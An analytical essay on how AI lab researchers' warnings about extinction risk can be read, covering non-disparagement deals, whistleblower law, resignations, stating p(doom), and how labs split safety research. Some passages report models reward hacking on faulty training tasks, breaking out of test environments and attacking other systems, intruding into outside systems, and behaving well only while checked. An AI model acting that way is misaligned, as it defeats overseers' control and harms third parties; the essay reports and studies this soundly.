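Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left. He put nearly $2 million in equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After Vox published the terms, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause that threatened former employees' equity. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises not to criticise the company. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. Sam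 McCandlish, one of its founders, said in July 2024 that the company would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise a safety concern.

These agreements make it hard to interpret what former employees said, or didn't say, before 2024. Those who signed may have stayed silent because they were content or because they weren't allowed to voice their concerns, so their silence wasn't a sign that few had serious worries.

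In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". It asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, which OpenAI had already done, and to tolerate public warnings when internal channels fail. The dispute over Korbak and his colleagues is partly about whether companies should tolerate such warnings.

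### Rules around a stock market listing

A company that plans to sell shares in the United States must not promote them before investors can read a full account of the business. Lawyers call this time the quiet period. In 2004, about a week before Google's listing, Playboy published an interview with the company's founders. Google had to add the whole interview to its prospectus, the document that describes an offering to investors, and warned that it might have to buy shares back if a court found it had broken the rules.

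Anthropic confidentially filed its plans for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to Nolan, so its researchers' warnings in September fell within its quiet period. Quiet-period rules restrict a company and the people who speak for it, and they also give the company a reason to say little in reply to such warnings. Samuel Marks began his posts by saying that he was writing in a personal capacity, perhaps because of the listing or perhaps just to be accurate.

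The same laws push companies to be open about bad news. A prospectus has to describe the serious risks, and shareholders can sue over any it leaves out. Anthropic's filing contains a warning of "existential" risks, according to a headline in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Mishandling Of Sensitive Information*. Anthropic could hardly have forbidden employees to mention these risks while its lawyers were including them in the prospectus.

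Anthropic's employees also gained some protection when the company went public. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids listed companies to retaliate against staff who report suspected shareholder fraud to a supervisor or the government. An employee who believes Anthropic has misled investors about a model's safety could now rely on the Act. OpenAI's staff will not have this protection until their company goes public too.

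### The cost of embarrassing an employer

Some pressure to keep quiet is unwritten. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI. Feldman and colleagues find it telling that he thought he had to leave. Hinton gave a milder explanation, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers without considering how this affected Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly. He was also 75 and ready to retire. Google doesn't seem to have silenced him, but he had evidently been holding back out of consideration for his employer.

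Helen Toner faced more direct pressure. In October 2023, while on OpenAI's board, she co-wrote an academic paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. The New York Times reported that Altman reprimanded her and told colleagues that criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Junior researchers who see a director reprimanded for a few paragraphs in an academic paper will probably hesitate to criticise their employer on X.

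Researchers still post a great deal on social media. Curi describes the labs' rules on it as "largely freewheeling" and calls them a perk of the job. Top researchers boast, insult rivals and argue about the AI race, though less sought-after staff may interpret the same rules more cautiously.

### What whistleblower law protects

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It forbids labs from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic" risk. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection, point out that the threshold is high, since the risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Human extinction would qualify, but a researcher would have to show reasonable grounds for thinking that the company's activities posed such a danger, and a p(doom)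 alone might not be enough.

The law also protects employees who report violations of SB 53 itself. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who could show that executives were lying to the public about this risk would therefore be protected in reporting it.

SB 53's special protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so it probably includes Hubinger but not an engineer who trains models. Other employees can use an older California law, but it covers suspected breaches of the law, not legal dangers. SB 53 also requires the employee to report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the right responsibilities. It does not protect a researcher who goes to a newspaper, to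 METR or to X.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects a wider group, including contractors, shareholders and former staff. Since August 2026 it has explicitly covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, so an employee could report a company for ignoring a danger of losing control of a model. The directive also protects people who go public, but only if they first reported to the authorities and didn't get proper action in time, or have good reason to think that the danger to the public is imminent. Because it covers breaches of law, it offers little to someone who thinks a company is being reckless without breaking any rules. It is also of limited use to researchers outside the EU, such as those in San Francisco or London.

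The US Congress is considering a broader law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover current and former employees and contractors, including those who report a serious danger that isn't yet illegal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

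Any such law protects employees only if they can prove retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove the real reason, and that other employees draw their own conclusions.

### Coxon's resignation and the replies

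Researchers had resigned in protest before Jacob Coxon did. William Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024 and later told a Senate committee that he no longer trusted the company to make responsible decisions on its own. Jan Leike followed that May, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman replied that they might delay releases until models met their safety bar, as Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic because "the world is in peril" from AI and other things, and because he felt he couldn't act with enough integrity there.

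Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on the first and largest stage of training, resigned on 8 September 2026, a few days after METR's report on the Hugging Face attack shocked him. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes most of his posts. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He called the attack a warning shot that made an agreement between American labs more likely, and asked other researchers to demand different conditions instead of just getting on with their work.

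In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) notes that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but didn't call it fake. He also left the industry, so his attack on Anthropic didn't help a new employer.

His most serious claim for anyone trying to learn from what labs say is that many executives and senior researchers choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. He named nobody, so the claim is hard to check. Two public statements by Dario Amodei may illustrate it. In February he told the New York Times that AI safety was "a complex engineering problem" and that something would probably go wrong with someone's system. In 2025 he had put the chance of things going really badly at 25%. Both statements may be honest, but someone who read only the first would think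 he was much less worried than the second suggests.

People can misrepresent their beliefs in private too. At a company where alarm is normal, a researcher may sound more frightened at lunch than he is, just as he may sound calmer in an interview, because he adjusts to his listeners. Coxon's claim is a good reason to suspect that public statements understate fear among senior people at the labs, but it doesn't show by how much.

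Hubinger replied on X that Coxon was correct. Marks said that concern rises with seniority and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Anthropic didn't disown either of them. When CNN asked for comment, the company pointed to a second post by Hubinger, in which he called the risk from current models low, according to Scripps News. In the days that followed, Amodei and Altman both endorsed pacing frontier research. Altman had already suggested in July that companies might need to slow down to give society time to adapt.

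All this counts against the idea that labs simply silence their doomers. Two senior Anthropic employees publicly agreed with a man who had just called their company irresponsible, and did so weeks before it sold shares. But they were supporting an opinion that Anthropic's chief executive largely shares. An employee announcing that the fears were overblown, or describing an unpublished test result that made a current model look dangerous, would be stronger evidence of the company's tolerance.

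### The charge of fear marketing

Axios reports that critics quickly called Hubinger's post a calculated advertisement for Anthropic's technology, while others thought it was a terrible blunder. Coxon's posts drew over 170 million views, according to Understanding AI, and interviews on CNN, CBS and Fox News, which is more attention than any company could easily buy.

But the details don't fit a planned campaign very well. Coxon was criticising Anthropic, and he had given up his shares by leaving so early. Hubinger wrote that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence, which a company trying to attract investors would be unlikely to advertise. A company running a campaign would presumably have repeated the alarming post, but Anthropic sent reporters to the reassuring one. Hubinger also has ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was warning about superintelligence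 long before Anthropic existed.

A weaker version of the charge is harder to dismiss. Anthropic may let employees talk about extinction partly because such talk does the company little harm and makes it seem honest and important. This could happen without anyone planning it. If so, outsiders will hear more about distant superintelligence than about faults in current products, though each warning could still be sincere. One test would be whether Anthropic becomes less tolerant of such talk if it starts to frighten away customers or shareholders.

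### How people mishear a probability

Hubinger wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". A CNN story carried by Scripps News gave his figure as "under 10%", probably because somebody misread the ">" sign. The error matters a lot, since "under 10%" could describe a sceptic who puts the chance at one in a million. But the correct figure is also vague, because it could mean 11% or 90%.

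Readers could also confuse the time frames. Coxon wrote about the end of this decade, roughly four years away, and Hubinger about the next ten years. Because Hubinger said Coxon was correct, readers could easily conclude that Hubinger expected a 10% chance of extinction by about 2030. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would mean about 4% over four (1 − 0.9^0.4). Hubinger fears systems that don't exist yet, so he might put the risk over the next four years even lower.

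Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, in which the median respondent gave a 10% chance of disaster from people losing control of advanced AI. Both figures are 10%, but Hubinger's covered a decade, while the survey set no time limit and counted permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. At a constant rate, 10% in a decade would become about 41% in 50 years (1 − 0.9⁵). Hubinger may therefore have been considerably more worried than the typical respondent.

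He also wrote that "we" believe AI could kill everyone. Some readers will have taken this as Anthropic's official position, and others as the opinion of all its staff. The percentage was his own estimate. The word "could" adds to the confusion, because someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 60% can both use it.

Hubinger's warning is about future superintelligence, and the most common mistake is probably to think it is about the chatbots people already use. Axios compares it to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison gets the timing right, because the warning isn't about the plane they are sitting in. But it is misleading because Boeing can estimate the risk of a crash from millions of flights, and Hubinger has no such record for superintelligence.

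### How to state a p(doom)

Despite these problems, giving a number is better than speaking only of a "serious risk", because people interpret such phrases differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had overseen the report, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues later found that many people reading the UN climate panel's reports took "very likely", which the panel defines as over 90%, to mean much less. People came closer to the panel's meaning when the number appeared next to the words.

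So a researcher should give a number and say what it refers to. That means naming the event, such as the death of every human or of at least one in ten, and giving a date. It also means stating any assumption about regulation, as Marcus Williams did when he gave his 70%. A researcher who shared Hubinger's general outlook might write this, with figures invented for the example:

"I think there is about a 12% chance that AI kills everyone by the end of 2036, if companies and governments carry on much as they do now. I put the chance of superintelligence by then at 60%, and the chance that it would kill everyone if built at 20%. This is my own judgement, and nobody can measure the risk. Today's models add almost nothing to it."

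If a researcher gives separate views on timing and danger, readers can see whether they disagree with the researcher about the timing, as a capability sceptic would, or about the danger, as a risk sceptic would.

Uncertainty is harder to express, because if the researcher writes "between 1% and 23%", some readers will remember only the 23%. Explaining what the number depends on would be more useful. Suppose the researcher's 20% comes from being unsure about one argument, for instance Hubinger's argument that training on very long tasks will produce models that fake good behaviour. The researcher thinks superintelligence would be 38% likely to kill everyone if the argument is right and 2% likely if it is wrong, and gives each possibility even odds. The overall risk is about 23% if the argument is right and about 1% if it is wrong. Readers now know which experiments to watch, and they can hold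 the researcher to a lower number if the results are reassuring.

Most reporters will have room for one sentence of this, so the first sentence should make sense alone. It should give the event and the date, and use the words "about" or "more than" rather than symbols, which can be misread.

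## How research effort is divided

A lab's leaders have to decide how many researchers and chips each safety problem gets, even if they decline to state a p(doom). If they think today's methods will keep a superintelligence under control, they should spend most of the money on preventing misuse and on errors that hurt customers. If they expect those methods to fail, they should look for the failure now, while models are still weak enough to study safely. Any division of the budget therefore leans towards the doomers or the sceptics, even if nobody at the lab has said so.

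### What the labs are planning for

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios that differ in how hard alignment is. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are mostly enough, and the main dangers are misuse and upheavals such as widespread automation. In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

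Anthropic planned different work for three scenarios, depending on how hard alignment proves to be. If it is easy, Anthropic's research would mostly help deliver the benefits of AI sooner, and staff may turn to helping policymakers. In the intermediate scenario, they would find safe ways to train powerful models and share them with other companies. In the pessimistic scenario, they would collect evidence that safety techniques don't work and try to persuade the world to stop. Anthropic calls this a portfolio approach because it does some work for every scenario.

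The document concedes a lot to the doomers. It says the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful AI exists, and that Anthropic should assume it may be in a bad scenario until it has enough evidence that it isn't. This is why the company made what it called a "big, risky bet" on interpretability, which might show whether a model that passes every test behaves safely only during testing.

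Anthropic gave no probabilities for its three scenarios, so readers can't work out how large each part of its research portfolio should be. It said only that safety research is most likely to have an outsized effect in the intermediate scenario. In all three, advanced AI arrives. Anthropic admitted that its picture of rapid progress might be "completely wrongheaded" and that working on AI might have biased its staff, yet it planned nothing for a future in which progress stalls, as capability sceptics expect.

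OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* takes a clearer side. The company used to imagine AGI as a sudden event to rehearse for. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks it can make the next system safe by learning from the current one, an approach it calls iterative deployment. This makes sense if early mistakes are survivable and resemble later ones, which is roughly what the doomers deny. The version that thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* calls OpenAI's earlier caution "disproportionate" to the apparent power of the systems, while the company's own page uses the milder "outsized".

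Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the statement tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* that a predictable trend isn't safe if it leads somewhere terrible. That seems right, since capability can rise smoothly past the point where a system could defeat attempts to correct it. OpenAI's best answer is that regular releases give people more chances to notice trouble before that point.

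OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that existing tests had missed. Staff paused access, built new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that the experience supported iterative deployment. A doomer could cite the same episode as proof that a lab's tests don't catch a new kind of failure until it happens. Neither conclusion is unreasonable, because OpenAI could recover from this failure.

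Google DeepMind's position is somewhere between these. The 2025 AGI safety paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues also assumes that capabilities won't make large sudden jumps. It concentrates on misuse and misalignment and gives much less space to honest mistakes and wider social disruption. It proposes to counter misalignment by training the model well, and by monitoring it and restricting its access in case the training fails. Planning for failed training is a partial concession to the doomers, but it wouldn't satisfy Soares, who expects a superintelligence to get past the monitoring too.

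### What each camp would fund

Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that technical work won't be finished in time would spend little on making models behave better. They would instead fund evidence that might persuade governments to stop AI development, and ways of checking that companies and countries had stopped. A worried researcher like Hubinger, who thinks alignment is hard but possible, would fund interpretability, experiments with deliberately misaligned models, and studies of training on very long tasks. The two could give the same p(doom) and still want different budgets, because they disagree about whether technical research can help.

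A risk sceptic would probably choose the work in Anthropic's optimistic scenario, such as preventing misuse, reducing bias and studying AI's effect on jobs. Eric Xing, who thinks that building a virus is far harder than doom scenarios suggest, might move money from research on biological weapons to research on fraud.

Capability sceptics would care more about whether present systems work. They would fund research into reducing factual errors and studies of what happens when hospitals and schools use AI. Yann LeCun would also want research into other kinds of AI, since he thinks language models are the wrong path. None of them would see much point in studying how a superhuman system might deceive its makers.

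All three camps could agree on protecting models from theft and monitoring AI agents inside company networks. A lab whose researchers disagree can start with this work, but it still has to divide the rest of the budget.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab has one research budget and considers three scenarios, in which alignment is easy, intermediate or hard. Each scenario has a stake, meaning how much good research on it would do if that scenario turned out to be the real one. The stakes are 1, 3 and 5. The value of research grows with the square root of effort, so four times the effort gives twice the result. If p is a scenario's probability, s its stake and x its share of the budget, the lab wants to make the sum of

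p × s × √x

as large as possible. A little extra effort on a scenario adds value at the rate p × s ÷ (2√x). In the best plan this rate is the same for every scenario, since otherwise the lab could gain by moving money to the one with the highest rate. So √x must be proportional to p × s, and each share must be proportional to (p × s)².

An optimist and a pessimist who agree on the stakes would then divide the budget like this:

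| Scenario | Stake | Optimist's probability | Optimist's share | Pessimist's probability | Pessimist's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 60% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Intermediate | 3 | 30% | 57% | 30% | 8% |
| Hard | 5 | 10% | 18% | 60% | 92% |

For the optimist, the three values of (p × s)² are 0.36, 0.81 and 0.25, which add up to 1.42. The optimist would therefore spend 0.36/1.42, or 25%, of the budget on the easy scenario, while the pessimist would spend almost nothing on it. The two researchers agree about the stakes, how research pays off and the probability of the intermediate scenario, so whoever chooses the remaining probabilities largely determines how the budget is divided.

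The optimist and the pessimist each think the other's plan would achieve only about 63% of what the budget could. If they compromise by averaging their probabilities, 77% of the money still goes to the hard scenario, because its stake is so large. By their own estimates, the pessimist would then get 97% of the possible value and the optimist only 80%. Giving each of them control of half the budget works better overall, with the optimist getting 92% and the pessimist 88%. Labs with serious internal disagreement could therefore give each side some money to direct, instead of arguing until one side wins.

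The stakes matter as much as the probabilities. A stake of 5 assumes that research can still achieve a lot when alignment is very hard, but in Anthropic's pessimistic scenario the problem is essentially unsolvable and research can only supply a warning. If that warning is worth 1 instead of 5, the pessimist should put 69% of the budget into the intermediate scenario and 31% into the hard one. That may be why Anthropic concentrates on the intermediate scenario, and it is a reasonable one. But nobody can measure these stakes, and because the formula squares them, doubling the estimate for a scenario quadruples that scenario's weight. A researcher can therefore justify a preferred topic with a fairly small change to the estimated stakes.

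### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the largest public commitment any lab had made to the harder scenarios. It named human extinction as a possible result of superintelligence and set a four-year target for working out how to control such systems. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would lead a new team, and OpenAI would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the problem.

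*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never got anything close to that. It received a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Most of the six said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever took part in a failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman and then stopped working with the team. No one else on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. One person disagreed, saying the shortage had existed from the beginning. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25.

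All six spoke anonymously, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew's 2026 summary of a New Yorker article, the team's share of compute was around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

In a 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, five US senators asked OpenAI about the promise, and what percentage of its compute went to safety research if it wasn't 20%. OpenAI answered that it would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). It also said it had never meant the compute for one team alone. Altman then wrote that the promise covered safety efforts "across the entire company", in a post that NDTV reproduces.

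The original announcement partly supports this defence, since OpenAI said there that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and "safety efforts" could include filtering abusive messages in a chatbot, so the company could keep Altman's version of the promise without keeping the original. It doesn't appear to have published figures that would show whether it has kept either.

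The promise was also vague about quantity. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last. Because OpenAI had tied the promise to the compute it owned in 2023, the team's share of the total would have shrunk under either of the first two readings as the company added more. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and doubled this every year, a team that got 20 units annually would go from 20% of the company's compute to 2.5% in the fourth year, and one that got 5 units would go from 5% to 0.6%.

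Breaking up the team may not have been a mistake in itself. OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research organisation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw some merit in this, though he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. People who train the next model can ignore a separate safety team more easily than a colleague on the same project. But that colleague will probably spend more time on the next release and less on a system that may be years away.

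Kahn reports that after Leike's resignation, Altman and Greg Brockman described a safety plan that relied much more on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. In the terms of the example, OpenAI moved effort from the hard scenario towards the easier ones. It didn't say that it now thought the hard scenario less likely, and competition for chips would explain the change just as well. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests that labs share computing resources for safety work, so that a shortage at one company doesn't interrupt its safety research. The labs worry that this could break competition law, and Felstead wants the US government to clarify the law.

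### Anthropic's reassigned engineers

In April 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It also moved some researchers from training new models to safeguards and security, and stopped developing most new product features. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Mythos, its newest model at the time, had become an attractive target for well-equipped attackers, and that staff were using far more autonomous agents than the old security measures could handle. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer.

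Anthropic had about 5,300 employees when it went public in November, so 150 people would be about 3% of that workforce and a larger share of its April staff. Pausing most new features must also have had a downside for the company. The move is therefore better evidence of priorities than a promise would be. It came before the company disclosed in July that its models had broken into outside systems, so it wasn't a response to bad publicity, unlike some of the year's training pauses.

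The effort is weaker evidence of which side Anthropic takes on extinction. A risk sceptic could support every part of it, and a company that cared only about profit would also want to stop thieves from copying its most valuable product. A doomer would welcome stronger barriers around the models but would point out that barriers don't change the models' goals. Anthropic also overlooked the tests that outside organisations ran for it, where the incidents disclosed in July took place.

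Some of Anthropic's work that spring did deal with the models' behaviour. It froze all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for faults, such as letting a model earn the reward by cheating. Researchers later trained a model on 80 faulty tasks of this kind. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree. Repairing such tasks helps with alignment and also gives customers a more honest product, so the optimist and the pessimist in the example could both fund this work.

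Security work displaced some longer-term research. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that in May the company postponed the first phase of its "moonshot" security projects from 15 May to 30 September, because it judged that ordinary improvements would do more good. One of the two projects was a prototype of an extremely secure research environment. Anthropic reported in October that it had broadly achieved both projects' goals, so the delay seems to have done little harm.

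Anthropic's October roadmap has dated goals for security, investigating attacks, monitoring its own AI development and two policy proposals, one on controlling the pace of progress. It has no dated goal for aligning models. Anthropic retired its previous alignment goal while it considers what would work better. Under that goal, staff had checked samples of training data against the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had found nothing that existing reviews were missing.

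The timing is awkward. In August Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In its later assessment of the July incidents, Anthropic called alignment "unsettled science" and acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. Still, the roadmap lists only some of the company's priorities, mostly those that need many departments to cooperate. Anthropic also said in the assessment that it was expanding its alignment training, so the missing goal doesn't mean the research has stopped.

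Handing alignment research to AI could change how effort is divided without anyone deciding that it should. *The Checklist*, a plan by an Anthropic researcher, relies on a surge of AI-assisted safety research before superhuman models take on important work. AI systems will probably make the fastest progress on problems where a benchmark can score their results. Anthropic got encouraging results when it used AI systems as researchers in an experiment, but it noted that the failures it studied were narrow and that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark. If so, the surge could do little about the central problem in the pessimistic scenario, a model that behaves well only while people are checking.

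### Counting safety papers by topic

No lab publishes a full breakdown of its staff or compute by safety topic, so outsiders count papers instead. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to the topic that fitted best. Improving human feedback accounted for 39% of the papers, interpretability for 24%, robustness (good behaviour in unusual situations) for 13%, and tests for dangerous capabilities for 11%. One paper covered deliberately misaligned models, and none covered controlling a model that its developers don't trust.

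Human feedback has the most obvious commercial value. Researchers developed it as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend. The least studied topics include some that Hubinger considers most important. Doomers therefore have their own reason to complain that business shapes safety research. The work on interpretability is harder to explain by commercial interest because it had little immediate commercial use, though labs can also publish it without giving much away to attackers.

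Delaney and colleagues expected companies to gain little additional reason to study deliberately misaligned models. Anthropic's experiment with the 80 faulty tasks suggests that they underestimated how quickly real incidents would give companies a reason to do so.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), that labs study hypothetical dangers and neglect harm from products people already use. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. They used keywords and then an OpenAI model to identify 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability. The companies' safety work was mostly on alignment and on testing, usually before release. Research on ethics and bias was much more prominent at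 the universities.

They also searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for terms connected with eight risky uses or faults. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with half its authors at OpenAI counted as half a paper for OpenAI. After this adjustment, 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers and 217 of the universities' 3,578 contained such terms. These are 4% and 6% of all their papers on generative AI, not only of those on safety. Because the universities published more than twice as many papers, rates are easier to compare than totals:

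| Topic | Company papers | University papers | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 53 | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 24 | 28 | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 6 | 16 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 7 | 15 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
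| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

### Whether commercial interest chooses the topics

Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps partly on commercial incentives, and the table offers some support for this. Companies published on accuracy at twice the universities' rate, and customers notice invented facts. Much of the harm from misinformation falls on people who aren't customers, and companies published on it at about a third of the universities' rate.

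Other rows fit the theory badly. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot has a reason to avoid research on flattery and addiction, yet the companies' rate was almost the same as the universities'. The rates for audits and copyright were also similar, although audits can embarrass a company and authors have sued several labs. These numbers are very small, and the search terms for flattery and addiction also included "reward hacking", which alignment researchers study for other reasons. None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction or with users forming relationships with chatbots. But if commercial pressure were the main reason for neglecting harm from products, the universities' rate should be far above 6%.

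Universities face a different difficulty because companies hold the records of how people use their products. Strauss and colleagues also blame what they call "x-risk" ideology, the concern with extinction that led many people into alignment research. A researcher who sincerely expects superintelligence within a few years would study models before release even if the work earned the company nothing. The counts can't separate this motive from a commercial one, because both favour work on alignment. They do show that a lab can neglect the risk sceptics' priorities without anyone acting in bad faith.

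The labs' best reply is that they publish only part of their work. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, the reports that companies issue with new models, which often contain tests for flattery or persuasion. Delaney and colleagues list other reasons for missing papers, including competition, national security and the effort of writing a paper. These gaps can make published papers a poor guide to how a lab divides its effort. If a lab completes 180 studies of alignment and 100 of harm from its products, then publishes half of the alignment studies and a tenth of the product studies, outsiders will see 90 papers on alignment and 10 on product harm. They may conclude that product harm gets 10% of the effort when it gets 36%.

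So the counts can't show that labs put little effort into studying harm from their products. They are better evidence that labs tell the public little about it. Commercial interest could easily explain that, since a detailed record of such harm would help anyone who wanted to sue. Labs have a better reason to withhold some work on robustness, which could teach attackers how to defeat a safeguard, but that reason hardly applies to a study of whether a chatbot flatters its users.

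## How outsiders can check what insiders say

Labs publish only part of their research and keep their newest models to themselves for months, so outsiders often have to rely on what researchers tell them. Outsiders should give a statement more weight the more likely researchers are to make it when it is true than when it is false.

### How much one statement is worth

Bayes' rule makes this exact. In its odds form, the rule is

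new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if the danger is grave ÷ chance of the statement if it isn't).

Suppose again that a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is grave, which is odds of 1 to 9. She asks a lab researcher, who either warns or reassures her. Suppose researchers would warn her 40% of the time if the danger is grave and 10% of the time if it isn't. A warning then multiplies her odds by four, making them 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. Researchers would reassure her 60% of the time if the danger is grave and 90% of the time if it isn't. Reassurance therefore multiplies her original odds by two thirds, making them 2 to 27, a probability of about 7%.

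These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If warnings also help sell the product, researchers might give them 30% of the time even when there is no grave danger. A warning would then raise her estimate only to about 13%.

| What the listener hears | Chance if the danger is grave | Chance if it isn't | Odds multiplied by | Her estimate moves from 10% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
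| Warning | 40% | 10% | 4 | 31% |
| Reassurance | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 7% |
| Warning, if warnings also sell | 40% | 30% | 1.33 | 13% |
| Reassurance, if warnings also sell | 60% | 70% | 0.86 | 9% |

If researchers often give warnings when there is nothing to fear, their reassurances are weaker evidence as well as their warnings, as the last row shows. People who accuse labs of selling fear usually discount only the warnings.

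If a warning would make the listener more worried, reassurance has to make her at least a little less worried. In the first example, she starts with an estimate of 10% and should expect a warning 13% of the time. Her estimates after a warning and after reassurance, weighted by how likely she is to hear each, average 10%. A doomer who takes Hubinger's post as proof of danger and a calm interview as proof of a cover-up breaks this rule. So does a sceptic who thinks calm researchers know best and frightened ones are advertising.

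The calculation also assumes that she picked a researcher at random, but the public hears from those who choose to speak. At a lab with 1,000 researchers and the rates in the first example, about 400 would be ready to warn her if the danger is grave and about 100 if it isn't. Somebody will probably resign in alarm either way, so one such resignation should multiply her odds by much less than four. The share of worried staff would be far better evidence, but nobody has published the representative survey needed to measure it.

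A second warning from the same lab is usually worth less than the first, because colleagues share evidence. If the second researcher had worked from entirely separate evidence, her warning would raise the odds fourfold again, to 16 to 9, or 64%. But with shared evidence, she might have an 80% chance of joining the first warning if the danger is grave and a 60% chance if it isn't. Her warning would then raise the listener's estimate only from 31% to 37%. If she disagreed instead, the estimate would fall to 18%, so when colleagues normally agree, a dissent deserves more attention than another warning.

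### Audits and compliance reviews

Nobody knows what these chances really are, so it is better to check the claim itself. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that most outside assessments still use only public information and public products. An assessor in that position can't tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which independent experts see confidential material, including training processes, records of decisions and how the company divides its computing power. An auditor with that access could have told the five senators whether OpenAI's safety researchers ever got their 20%.

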